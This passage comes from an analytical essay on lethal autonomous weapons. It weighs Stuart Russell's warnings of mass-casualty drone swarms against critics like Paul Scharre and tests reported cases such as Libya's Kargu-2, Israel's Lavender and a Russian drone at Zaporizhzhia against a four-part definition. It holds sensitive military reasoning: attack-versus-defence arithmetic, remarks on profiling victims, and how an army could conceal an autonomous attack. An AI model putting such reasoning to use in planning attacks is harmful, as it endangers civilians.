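The weapons also have to find their victims. Breaking Defense's 2019 article *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* describes a scenario in which drones hunt American officials at home, but the scenario depends on stolen government personnel records. An attacker without such records can target people who fit a visible profile, which is error-prone, or attack anyone at all. Neither approach helps if most people are indoors.

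Software may be the easiest part. Russell told the Lords that a self-driving car needs "eight 9s of reliability" (working 99.999999% of the time), while a weapon would typically have one nine at most. In the podcast he estimated that three good graduate students, perhaps with help from a few roboticists, could take six to eight weeks to build a machine that found one particular ambassador inside the United Nations building. He also told Breaking Defense that a Swiss government department had built some assassin drones to see whether they would work, and that they did. These claims concern prototypes, which are weak evidence of how reliably mass-produced copies would work.

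Russell agrees that the real barrier is mass production. He doubts that the Islamic State group could have set up a factory to make millions of autonomous weapons, although it did convert civilian drones on a small scale. In the podcast he predicted that terrorists with a few dozen autonomous weapons might kill about ten times as many people as a typical truck bomb, which he said kills 50 to 100. He said that autonomous weapons could wipe out a city or an ethnic group only if governments allowed large-scale manufacturing.

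The fourth step needs qualifying, because a few people could order the killing only after many others had designed, built and sold the weapons. A commentator for Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, asserts that "simple estimation" shows such weapons would not be difficult to mass-produce, but even if he is right, someone would still have to decide to build the factory.

### Swarms and drones side by side

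Kallenborn uses "drone swarm" only for drones that exchange information and adjust their behaviour to each other in pursuit of a shared objective, whereas news reports often call any large group of drones a swarm. He uses "drones en masse" for large numbers of drones that don't communicate autonomously and that people coordinate, either live or by programming them beforehand.

He gives three reasons why the difference between drones en masse and a swarm matters. People coordinating drones en masse reach the limits of their attention sooner. Drones en masse are harder to disrupt in one respect, because they exchange no messages an enemy could interfere with, though the link to their operators may still be vulnerable. They are also much simpler to set up, since commercial drones can fly en masse but would need difficult technical work to become a swarm. He expects that work to be hardest for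 non-state groups.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concedes that swarms aren't always easy to tell apart from drones en masse. One of Kallenborn's examples of a swarm is the light show of a thousand drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics. Drones in such shows normally follow flight paths written in advance, which would make them drones en masse by his definition.

Demonstrations of real swarming have been small compared with the numbers in Russell's argument. In a test that the US Department of Defense announced in January 2017, 103 unarmed microdrones made decisions collectively. Four years later, Russell said he knew of demonstrations with perhaps 250 drones, but none with 10,000 working as a single tactical unit. He thought a well-funded crash programme could produce such a swarm in less than two years, partly because AI systems had beaten professional players at video games that involve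 commanding large forces. But real drones, unlike units in a game, can run out of battery or lose sight of each other in smoke.

Sources disagree about whether armies have used true swarms. Kallenborn, in *Swarming Drones*, says that Israel was the first state to use one in combat, in May 2021, while an undated Royal Australian Air Force summary reports an argument that true swarming is not yet operational in any military. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, designed software to manage up to 690 drones, but when it was preparing to test 100, it had succeeded with only 25. A typical deployment used three drones run by three people, one of whom ordered the strikes, so the software was not yet saving much labour.

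Mass killing may not need a swarm, however. If the victims are unprotected and spread over a city, each weapon can search for people without knowing what the others are doing. Suppose that 10,000 weapons each choose one of 10,000 people at random. About 6,300 people would have at least one weapon pursuing them, and the rest would have none because many weapons would have chosen the same person. The attack would be a massacre even without coordination, though a swarm could make it deadlier by dividing up the targets.

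Coordination would help more against a defended place, where the attackers want their drones to arrive together and to make up for any that are lost. But Kallenborn points out that if one drone in a swarm makes a mistake and passes it on, 10,000 drones may act on it. Weapons that don't communicate cannot spread an error this way, though if they all run the same software, they may well each make the same error independently.

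So the lack of a demonstrated 10,000-drone swarm counts against Russell less than it first appears to. According to Kallenborn, the main limit on a swarm's size is the capacity to manage information passing between its members, and weapons that work alone have none to manage. His term "armed, fully autonomous drone swarm" (AFADS) excludes such weapons, but he says his conclusion extends to any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties.

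Kallenborn sometimes moves too quickly from the idea that drone swarms could be very large to the idea that they could be large at low cost. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, he writes that there are few limits on how large drone swarms can grow, so they could pass any threshold for mass destruction. His 2020 study gives the example of 10,000 drones, each carrying large bombs and missiles. Such a force could certainly kill many people, but it would be a large air force and cost as much as one. His later chapter, *Swarming Drones*, gives more weight to the obstacles, saying that swarms are vulnerable to countermeasures and need a strong industrial base.

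He has also suggested in the podcast that a million drones could do as much harm as the Hiroshima or Nagasaki bomb, though not as much as the largest hydrogen bombs. According to his 2020 study, between 90,000 and 146,000 people died at Hiroshima, including soldiers. To match that toll, between 9% and 15% of the million drones would each have to kill someone. Nobody has shown that autonomous weapons could achieve that rate in a city whose inhabitants have had time to hide.

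### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, responded to the film within weeks. His December 2017 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, "Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'", describes the film as "very much science fiction" (excerpted in CNAS, 2017).

According to Mind Matters (2018), an online technology magazine, Scharre accepted that the technology for the drones exists and noted that terrorists already have access to it. He objected to four of the film's assumptions: that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He judged these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

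Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark replied in the same magazine. They said that lethal micro-drones were already in production, and named the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres. The Switchblade is an imperfect example of a slaughterbot, since it is far bigger than the palm-sized machine in the film and has a human operator. But it does expose a weakness in Scharre's first point, because a government can build weapons that make a massacre possible without intending one. If it buys a hundred thousand small anti-personnel drones to fight an enemy army, it or a later government could use them against civilians.

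Some of Russell's later testimony supports Scharre, though. He told the Lords committee in 2023 that most people in AI were surprised at how slowly autonomous weapons had arrived. He attributed this partly to officials' worries about breaking the law and partly to the most talented AI researchers' refusal to work on such weapons. That is some evidence that governments were not rushing to build slaughterbots, but neither restraint would stop a government that cared little about the law and could find willing engineers.

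The argument about defences depends on what they have to protect. In a 2019 interview with Breaking Defense, after the reply had appeared, Scharre still maintained that small drones were vulnerable to jamming, microwaves, nets, bullets and other drones. He predicted that people would invest more in countermeasures as the threat grew. A friend of his had shot down an American drone in Iraq in 2005. Russell and his co-authors had cited the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941, as a warning against relying on defences.

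Kallenborn points out that a defence against assassination has failed completely if guards shoot down 19 of 20 drones and the last one kills a president. This reasoning doesn't apply to mass killing, where each interception may save a life. A defence that stopped 95% of the weapons would prevent roughly 95% of the deaths. In an attack with 10,000 weapons, 500 would still get through, but the attackers would need twenty times as many weapons to kill the same number of people as they would without the defence. Their costs would rise to match, and the preparations would be correspondingly harder to hide.

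Interception rates from small attacks are a poor guide to large ones. When 13 makeshift drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, the Russian military claimed to have destroyed or disabled them all. The group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed an air-defence launcher, and Kallenborn found no independent confirmation. He also describes a mathematical model by students at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which eight drones attacked an American destroyer and about four typically got through. Neither case resembles an attack on a city by thousands of drones. A defence that can stop 500 drones an hour would stop all of a raid by 500, but only 5% of a raid by 10,000 that arrives within the hour. A city's defenders would also have to protect people spread across the whole city, rather than a single base or ship.

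Scharre's doubts about terrorists are the best supported of his four. Kallenborn's favourite example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Before that, it tried to make biological weapons, with resources he estimates at about a billion dollars. One member fell into a vat of what the cult believed was botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest substances known, and was unharmed. The cult had money and wanted to kill people, but it lacked the skill to produce the weapon.

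Russell replies that Aum had to make its own toxin because no company sells biological weapons, whereas companies already advertise autonomous weapons. If factories produced them in bulk, he expects they would spread as Kalashnikov rifles have. In 2021 he estimated that 75 million Kalashnikovs were in private hands, and in 2023 he spoke of about 100 million outside government control. The comparison works for weapons as simple as a rifle, but drones depend on batteries and software that age, while an old rifle still fires after decades in storage. Kallenborn, who shares much of Russell's concern, expects groups of quadcopters to spread far more easily than large swarms that combine several types of advanced vehicle.

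Outside readers have tended to side with Russell. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a scholarly paper on catastrophic risk, calls the reply to Scharre a detailed rebuttal, and Kallenborn said in 2021 that he had found none of the counter-arguments in the exchange very convincing. The titles of the two sides' articles overstate their disagreement about the technology. Scharre grants that someone can build the drone, and Russell grants that terrorists could not make it by the million. They disagree about whether states will mass-produce it and whether those states could keep others from getting it.

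Much of the exchange also concerns terrorists, because the film does. A government that attacked part of its own population would not have to smuggle weapons across a border or buy them on a black market, and its victims would probably have no air defences, so two of Scharre's four objections would not apply. But it would probably have soldiers and police too, and unless it doubted that they would obey, it would gain less from autonomy than a small group would.

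### A million piloted drones

The war in Ukraine has made it much easier to believe one part of Russell's argument, that an arsenal of several hundred thousand weapons could be built. Ferguson (2025), who warns against cutting troop numbers too far in the hope that unmanned weapons will replace them, cites a December 2023 Reuters report that Ukraine planned to produce one million drones the following year. That figure was a government target rather than a count of drones built, and the word "drone" also covers unarmed surveillance models.

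The same figure weakens the idea that the need for operators keeps the numbers down. A million drones a year is about 2,740 a day. If each made a single half-hour flight with one pilot, 172 people on eight-hour shifts could fly them all, and crews of three would bring the number to 514. An army would need far more people to allow for rest, casualties, training and the length of the front. But people can pilot a very large number of drones if the flights are spread over a year. Autonomy would make the difference if all the drones had to fly in the same hour, which human pilots could not manage.

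A production target is also a poor guide to how many people the drones would kill. Russell told the Lords committee that piloted drones in Ukraine drop grenades on soldiers in trenches and direct artillery fire, and he thought they were probably raising casualties. When drones direct artillery, the artillery does the killing, so dividing deaths by the number of drones wouldn't give a lethality rate for a weapon that hunts people by itself. The target also doesn't include the price of such a weapon or show how many would survive a city's defences if they all arrived together.

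Russell warned the committee that a software update might be enough to make piloted drones autonomous if their on-board computers can fire their weapons, and the owner could send that update to every drone at once. The drones could then all attack at the same time, but their cameras, batteries and range would be unchanged.

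## Reported uses, tested against the definition

If a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one, a witness to an attack can't tell which of the two carried it out. Reports of autonomous killing are therefore hard to check, and journalists have used the phrase "killer robot" for several quite different things. Four tests help to tell them apart:

1. The attackers aimed at people, and not only at an object that people happened to be near.
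2. Software picked out those people because they matched a profile that others did not match.
3. The weapon attacked without anyone approving that particular attack.
4. The attacks affected large numbers of people.

The profile test is worded this way to exclude landmines. Anti-personnel mines attack people without anyone approving the attack, and they have killed and maimed a great many people over the decades. If "any human body" counted as a profile, they would pass all four tests. But anyone heavy enough will set one off, so mines do not distinguish between one person and another.

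No treaty sets a number for the test of scale. A threshold of hundreds of people is very low next to Russell's comparison with a hydrogen bomb, but most of the reported cases do not meet even that.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government attacked the troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar, near Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that convoys and retreating soldiers "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

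Several publications took this to mean that robots might have hunted people by themselves for the first time, but the passage supports a weaker claim. The panel wrote "or", so a piloted drone could have made any particular attack. A weapon that can attack without a data link may also still have had one connecting it to a pilot. The Verge journalist James Vincent made this second point in an article reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook.

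Vincent also understood the panel to mean that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from these weapons. In the panel's text, those words come straight after a mention of the Pantsir, an air-defence missile system, and refer to the Pantsirs. The passage does not record the death of anyone attacked by a Kargu-2.

The experts Vincent interviewed disagreed about what probably happened. Kallenborn thought the panel's wording "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find their targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that a Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said, "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that the same fighting involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it harder to say which weapon killed whom.

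Publicity from the manufacturer, STM, said that the drone's on-board algorithms could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." But after the panel's report became news, STM's chief executive told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. Both claims are weak evidence, since a company has reasons to exaggerate its product's abilities in a brochure and to play them down during a scandal. The settings of a drone recovered from the battlefield might have resolved the matter, but nobody has published any.

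The panel's list of weapons sent to Libya also includes an Israeli Harpy, which fits the definition of an autonomous weapon much more clearly. A Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, searching for air-defence radars by their emissions, and dives onto any radar it finds. It attracted far less attention, probably because it targets radars. Kallenborn told Vincent that a child walking down the street does not carry a high-powered radar, whereas image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

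### The drone swarm of May 2021

Kallenborn counts the drones Israel used in Gaza in May 2021 as the first true swarm in combat. News reports at the time said the swarm helped to locate, identify and attack Hamas militants, so the case may well meet the definition's requirement that the targets be people.

Drones can coordinate as a swarm without authority to attack. They might divide up a neighbourhood, search it, and send pictures to an officer who then orders a strike. The Ukrainian company Swarmer's system worked in much this way. A single drone, by contrast, could be fully autonomous. Public accounts of the Israeli operation do not establish whether software chose the militants or a person approved each attack, and they do not suggest that the operation killed large numbers of people.

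### Lavender and The Gospel

The evidence about Israel's targeting software is much more detailed and concerns far more people. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, based on testimony from six intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A man scored highly if his data resembled that of known members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said that Lavender listed as many as 37,000 men at one point.

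Lavender worked alongside two other systems. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, mainly recommended buildings and other structures as targets. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes the other, Where's Daddy?, which followed the people Lavender had identified and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that its target division used The Gospel to produce 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, and that the military attacked about half of them. He said the division had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

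The officers said that the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding that 90% of the entries were right. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 men were on the list by mistake. The army checked only people the software had already flagged, so the 90% already accounts for how rare militants are in the population. The figure could still be misleading because an entry could count as right if the man had a link to an armed group, which does not by itself make someone a lawful target. A lower cut-off score would also lengthen the list and probably add more mistakes.

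An officer then had to approve each strike. An excerpt in Longreads' *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024) says that early in the war the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone, or to examine the intelligence behind the choice. One source told Abraham that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure he was male. This check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or a policeman whose phone records looked suspicious.

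The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It called some of the claims baseless and said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that its directives require them to verify each target independently. The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but less over the review of targets, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did under pressure to find more targets. The testimony of six people who worked with the system is better evidence of daily practice than a summary of the rules, although the six are anonymous and could be mistaken or have grievances.

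If the officers are right, Lavender was used for profiled targeting on a very large scale. It was still a targeting decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, because a person had to act before each attack. Under the definition, this is true even if officers approved suggestions carelessly. If the definition were tightened so that a 20-second glance no longer counted as approval, whether the same equipment was an autonomous weapon would depend on how attentive the officer using it was.

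Even so, such approval may make little difference to how many people die. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, so 26 officers could finish in one eight-hour shift. One officer, quoted by the Guardian from testimony that +972 and Local Call shared with it, said he approved dozens of targets a day in this way. Fifty targets would take him about 17 minutes. The military could hardly have killed people much faster without him, because the pace would have depended on how quickly it could locate the men and send aircraft. He also did not think he improved the choice of targets, and said he had "zero added-value as a human".

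A person who approves attacks can still refuse, take more time, or talk to a journalist, and can later be questioned about what they knew. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from intelligence officers who used it. A weapon that chose and attacked its own targets would need fewer people involved, so fewer could give such an account.

### Locking on and searching in Ukraine

Reports of "AI drones" in Ukraine cover two different functions. In the more common one, a pilot chooses the target and the software only steers the drone towards it. In the other, the software searches for and selects the target.

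NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the first kind. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a small attack drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of military units already use. In a field outside Kyiv, a pilot flew one by hand, selected an old car that an employee was driving down a dirt road, and waited for a red flash to show that the drone had locked on. He let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The software takes over for the last 500 metres, which helps when jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. A company tester said that the software recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects, among other things, and that humans select the target.

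This drone fails the approval test because the pilot has already chosen what it will hit. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that it was "not unthinkable" that drones would one day choose their own targets. He argued that Ukraine will lose if Russia lets software make decisions in microseconds while Ukraine relies on people who need minutes or hours. McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that incentives like this will remove people from targeting completely.

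Official figures do not separate drones that help a pilot aim from drones that hunt for targets by themselves. According to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове стават все по-автономни*, a Bulgarian report based on Business Insider's coverage, Ukraine's defence ministry said in August that its units were striking targets with more than 70 systems that use artificial intelligence and computer vision. The ministry eventually wants every drone at the front to have such software. The companies in the report say that they leave decisions about the use of force to people.

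Ukrainian experts interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* were also cautious. One thought it too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons, because an operator would still have to guide the drone to the target area. If it lost contact, the drone could then search for the target and identify it on its own. A drone that attacked what it found there would already fit the usual definition, because the operator's part would end once the drone reached the area, and the operator would not know exactly what it would hit. The expert also worried, more convincingly, that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

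The best evidence that a drone has searched for and chosen a target comes from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station there, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which spoke to Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They said the drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that the half-dozen or so in the group transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found small commercial Nvidia computers in the wreckage. The officials said the computer in the drone that struck was not encrypted, so experts could examine its maps and the code listing the kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

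The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have approved its final choice of target. But a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, so the evidence that the drone made a choice comes from its code. The investigators believe that an operator sent the drone towards the petrol station and that the software then picked an object there, such as a propane tank.

This evidence calls for some caution because most of it came from Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine is at war with Russia. The officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones with the computers inside, but the article did not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computers were its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, but that does not show what the software was doing.

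The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way to its target, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing three. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. If the investigators are right, the weapon was autonomous, but it did not select the people it killed or use a profile of a person, so better recognition of human beings would not necessarily have saved them.

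Tom's Hardware reports that another Russian weapon, the V2U, has been in combat since February 2025. It says Russia tested the V2U's ability to choose its own targets for months before trying similar guidance on the Molniya, the mass-produced type of drone used in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine has run its own trials against fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza says nobody has reported deaths from them.

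According to Tom's Hardware, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. This claim comes closer to the weapon that Russell fears. If the drones searched for soldiers and attacked them without approval, the case would pass the tests for people and for lack of approval, and perhaps the profile test. But "autonomous mode" could also describe a drone that locks on to a soldier after a pilot has chosen him, or one that attacks a vehicle with soldiers inside. Fedorov was in a position to know, but he was also a prominent advocate of military technology, and no one has confirmed the claim from wreckage or code.

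### Sudan and the Middle East in 2026

By 2026 ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* was describing these weapons as "already a reality". That was true of the Harpy decades ago. The more important change is in how armies use them. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces, the Red Cross said that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, in areas without civilians and under close supervision. The attack on Zaporizhzhia, in a city and without a radio link, differed in nearly every respect.

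Elsewhere the public evidence is thinner. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that activists said armed drones able to strike independently had already been deployed in some conflicts, though not widely (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times). Activists have an interest in showing that the danger has arrived, so their admission that use is not widespread is perhaps more credible than their claim that the drones have been deployed.

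Both sides in Sudan's civil war have attacked towns with drones. A massacre by drone does not show that software selected the victims, because a pilot can also attack a market or a hospital deliberately. Investigators would need evidence like the code from Zaporizhzhia to show that software made the choice, and no such evidence has settled the question for Sudan.

In the Middle East, the best-documented reports of 2026 concern software that finds targets, rather than weapons that attack them on their own. Haaretz, an Israeli newspaper, obtained internal military documents about a system called Server in the Sky, which runs on computers inside Israel's Hermes drones. It detects and classifies targets in flight and determines whether to pass the information to command centres, aircrew or troops on the ground. Israel used these drones extensively over Gaza and later over Iran. A separate set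 of ten cameras allows a single drone to monitor up to 80 square kilometres.

Some of the drones with this software also carried out strikes, so the same aircraft may carry the equipment both to find a target and to attack it. Even then, the approval test depends on whether a person decides to fire. As Haaretz describes it, the drones share targets with Israeli forces, which is decision support like Lavender's, except that the analysis is done in the air.

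### Which properties have appeared together

The table gives the result for each case, with mines for comparison. "Unknown" means that the public evidence doesn't settle the point.

| Case | Aimed at people | Profile picked them out | No approval of each attack | Large numbers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Yes | No, anyone heavy enough | Yes | Yes, over many years |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Probably, in part | Unknown | Unknown | No evidence |
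| Israeli swarm, Gaza, 2021 | Reportedly | Unknown | Unknown | No evidence |
| Lavender, Gaza | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, up to 37,000 listed |
| The Gospel, Gaza | Mainly buildings | Mainly a profile of objects | No | Yes |
| Ukrainian lock-on drones | Sometimes | No, a pilot chose the target | No | Unknown |
| Russian drones, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | No, an object | No, a profile of objects | Very probably | No, three killed |
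| Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | Claimed | Unknown | Claimed | No evidence |
| Israel's Hermes drones | Unknown | Unknown | No evidence | Unknown |
| Drones in Sudan, 2026 | Often | No evidence | No evidence | Yes |

No confirmed case has all four properties. If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender has three and lacks only the autonomous attack. But the figure of 37,000 is the number of people on a list, and nobody has published how many of them Israel attacked because they were on it. Mines also have three of the properties, but they can't tell one person from another. Among the newer weapons, the best evidence for attacks without approval comes from Zaporizhzhia, where the drones were searching for objects, not people.

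Drones like those at Zaporizhzhia could not simply work from Lavender's list, because the two systems rely on different kinds of information. Lavender drew on surveillance records, and a drone's camera can't see whom a man has telephoned. To find him, the drone would have to recognise his face or clothing from the air, which is error-prone. A person is much harder to recognise than a propane tank, and can go indoors.

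The absence of a confirmed case is also weaker evidence than it looks that no such attack has happened. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Investigators learned what they did about the Zaporizhzhia drones because some failed to explode and the computers weren't encrypted. An army that wanted to hide an autonomous attack on people could encrypt the software and say a pilot had been in control.

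## Selective killing and indiscriminate killing as different wrongs

Existing treaties show which laws a mass killing by autonomous weapons would break, even though no case has been confirmed. The answer depends largely on whether the weapon kills people by mistake or kills exactly the people its owner chose. Better recognition software would make mistakes rarer, but it would also help an owner who wanted to commit a massacre.

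### Five kinds of unlawful killing

The definitions come from three treaties. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) is the oldest. *Additional Protocol I* (1977) supplements the Geneva Conventions and sets rules for attacks in international armed conflicts, which are mostly wars between states. The *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (1998) lists the crimes for which the court can try individuals.

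| Wrong | Definition | Only in war? |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate attack | An attack that is of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction, because the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon or method that cannot be so directed or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires | Yes |
| Disproportionate attack | An attack expected to cause incidental harm to civilians or their property that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Yes |
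| Deliberate attack on civilians | Making the civilian population, or individual civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities, the object of an attack | Yes |
| Persecution | Intentionally and severely depriving people of fundamental rights, contrary to international law, because of their group's identity, in connection with another crime under the Statute and as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians | No |
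| Genocide | Killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or committing one of four other listed acts, with the intent to destroy all or part of that group as such | No |

The Protocol treats a disproportionate attack as one type of indiscriminate attack, although in ordinary speech the two are different. A missile that hits the right officer on a crowded bus is precise, but the attack may still be indiscriminate in law because of the expected harm to the other passengers. Accurate target recognition therefore can't prevent every indiscriminate attack.

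A weapon that kills only civilians, and never misses, is harder to classify. Its use fits the opening words of the definition of an indiscriminate attack, because it is not directed at a military objective. But the rest of the definition describes attacks that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, and this weapon distinguishes between them very well. The clearer charge against its user is deliberately attacking civilians. A rule aimed only at indiscriminate weapons might not cover it, and indiscriminateness is one of the properties people usually associate with weapons of mass destruction.

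Persecution also covers political, cultural and gender groups, which the definition of genocide leaves out. Using Russell's imagined swarm to kill a city's men and boys would be persecution on grounds of gender, as well as murder and extermination. It would also be genocide if the victims belonged to a protected group and the attackers meant to destroy at least part of that group. Neither crime has a minimum number of victims, but persecution must be part of a wider attack that follows a state's or organisation's policy, whereas genocide depends on the killers' intent.

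### Three thought experiments

A hypothetical autonomous weapon recognises every member of one ethnic group in a country, kills them all and harms nobody else. No camera could do this, but assuming perfect accuracy isolates one wrong, the killing of people for belonging to a group. If the owner means to destroy the group, this is genocide. It is also persecution and extermination, and in wartime a deliberate attack on civilians. Some of the dead may be enemy soldiers, whom an army could lawfully have attacked as soldiers, but the definition of genocide makes no exception for them.

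The wrong lies mainly in how the weapon is used, since the same machine with another profile might attack only tanks. The manufacturer could share the guilt, because the Rome Statute covers anyone who provides the means for a crime in order to facilitate it. Prosecutors in a genocide case have to prove intent, and a profile describing the group might serve as evidence because it would record whom the owner meant to kill. A careful killer might avoid leaving this evidence by describing the victims by district and age instead, or by deleting the profile.

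Suppose an autonomous weapon kills only uniformed enemy soldiers, and kills 200,000 of them in a week. The Protocol sets no limit on how many enemy soldiers an army may kill, and a fleeing soldier is still a lawful target. But it protects medics and chaplains, who may wear the same uniform, and soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to defend themselves. It also forbids ordering that there be no survivors. A weapon that selected its targets only by their uniform would therefore kill some people unlawfully, even if it never attacked a civilian.

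An autonomous weapon might search for hours, during which many soldiers could surrender. Armies lawfully fire artillery shells, which can't accept a surrender either, but a shell lands soon after it is fired. Additional Protocol I protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight. A commander who sent an autonomous weapon where surrenders were likely could hardly use its poor ability to recognize them as an excuse. The commander is at fault for using a weapon with that defect.

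If the weapon recognised medics, the wounded and surrendering soldiers perfectly, it might break none of these rules, although starting the war could still be a crime of aggression. Some philosophers would accept its use. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) defends autonomous weapons as morally permissible under just war theory, without resting the case on the total number of lives saved. Neil Renic, a critic of these weapons at the University of Copenhagen, has allowed that some uses are less troubling, such as against uniformed enemies on the deck of a ship, far from civilians (Computer Weekly, *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life*, 2024). The law treats the killing of 200,000 soldiers differently from the killing of 200,000 civilians, though anyone who thinks only the death toll matters will find them equally bad.

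Finally, suppose that soldiers with rifles kill the ethnic group from the first example, under orders. The crime is the same, because the definition of genocide does not depend on the weapon, but more people are guilty of it. Under the Rome Statute, an order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity is always manifestly unlawful, so no soldier can escape responsibility by saying that he obeyed. Hardly anyone would say that the massacre by rifle is much less bad than the same massacre by machine, which suggests that the wrong does not lie mostly in the machine. An objection to autonomy itself has to show that autonomy makes such killing easier to carry out or harder to stop, or that it wrongs the victims in some further way.

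### Arkin and Russell on precision

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that autonomous weapons might eventually spare civilians better than soldiers do. His paper *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* begins with the war crimes that people commit out of revenge, fear, frustration and other causes. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure what it has seen, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It could also have better senses than a person, including radar that penetrates walls, and could combine information from many sources more quickly.

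A robot could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to make new information fit what they already believe. This is thought to have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin adds that robots working alongside soldiers could report any crimes they observed, and that their presence alone might improve the soldiers' behaviour.

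Arkin asks only that a robot obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, not that it be perfect. If engineers could build such a robot, he thinks armies might have a moral duty to use it. He compares this duty with Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities should use precision-guided weapons. But he expected progress to come "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations in wars between states. His laboratory had tested a prototype in simulation. He supported a moratorium until such weapons could meet international standards.

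Russell objects, much as he did to the American and British delegations, that the argument assumes the occasions for killing will stay the same. He compares this to assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they had once used spears. He also finds it inconsistent to say that the trained soldiers of civilised nations are bad at following the rules of war, yet assume that dictators and terrorists will follow them well enough never to misuse robots.

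The charge of inconsistency is fair against anyone who promises that autonomous weapons in general will make war more humane. It is less fair to Arkin, who wanted to confine them to a few situations and accepted that the technology could lead to dystopian futures. Still, an army that owned such weapons could use them outside those situations. Arkin lists proliferation and "mission creep" among the objections, though he believes there are good answers to them.

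Arkin and Russell worry mostly about different culprits. Most of the causes of war crimes on Arkin's list concern soldiers who lose control or misunderstand their orders. A robot without anger won't burn down a village in revenge for a dead friend. Russell worries about the people who give the orders. If a government wants everyone in the village dead, a robot that follows instructions more reliably than a soldier is a better tool. Progress in recognition could reduce Arkin's problem while making Russell's worse.

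### Precedents for killing by category

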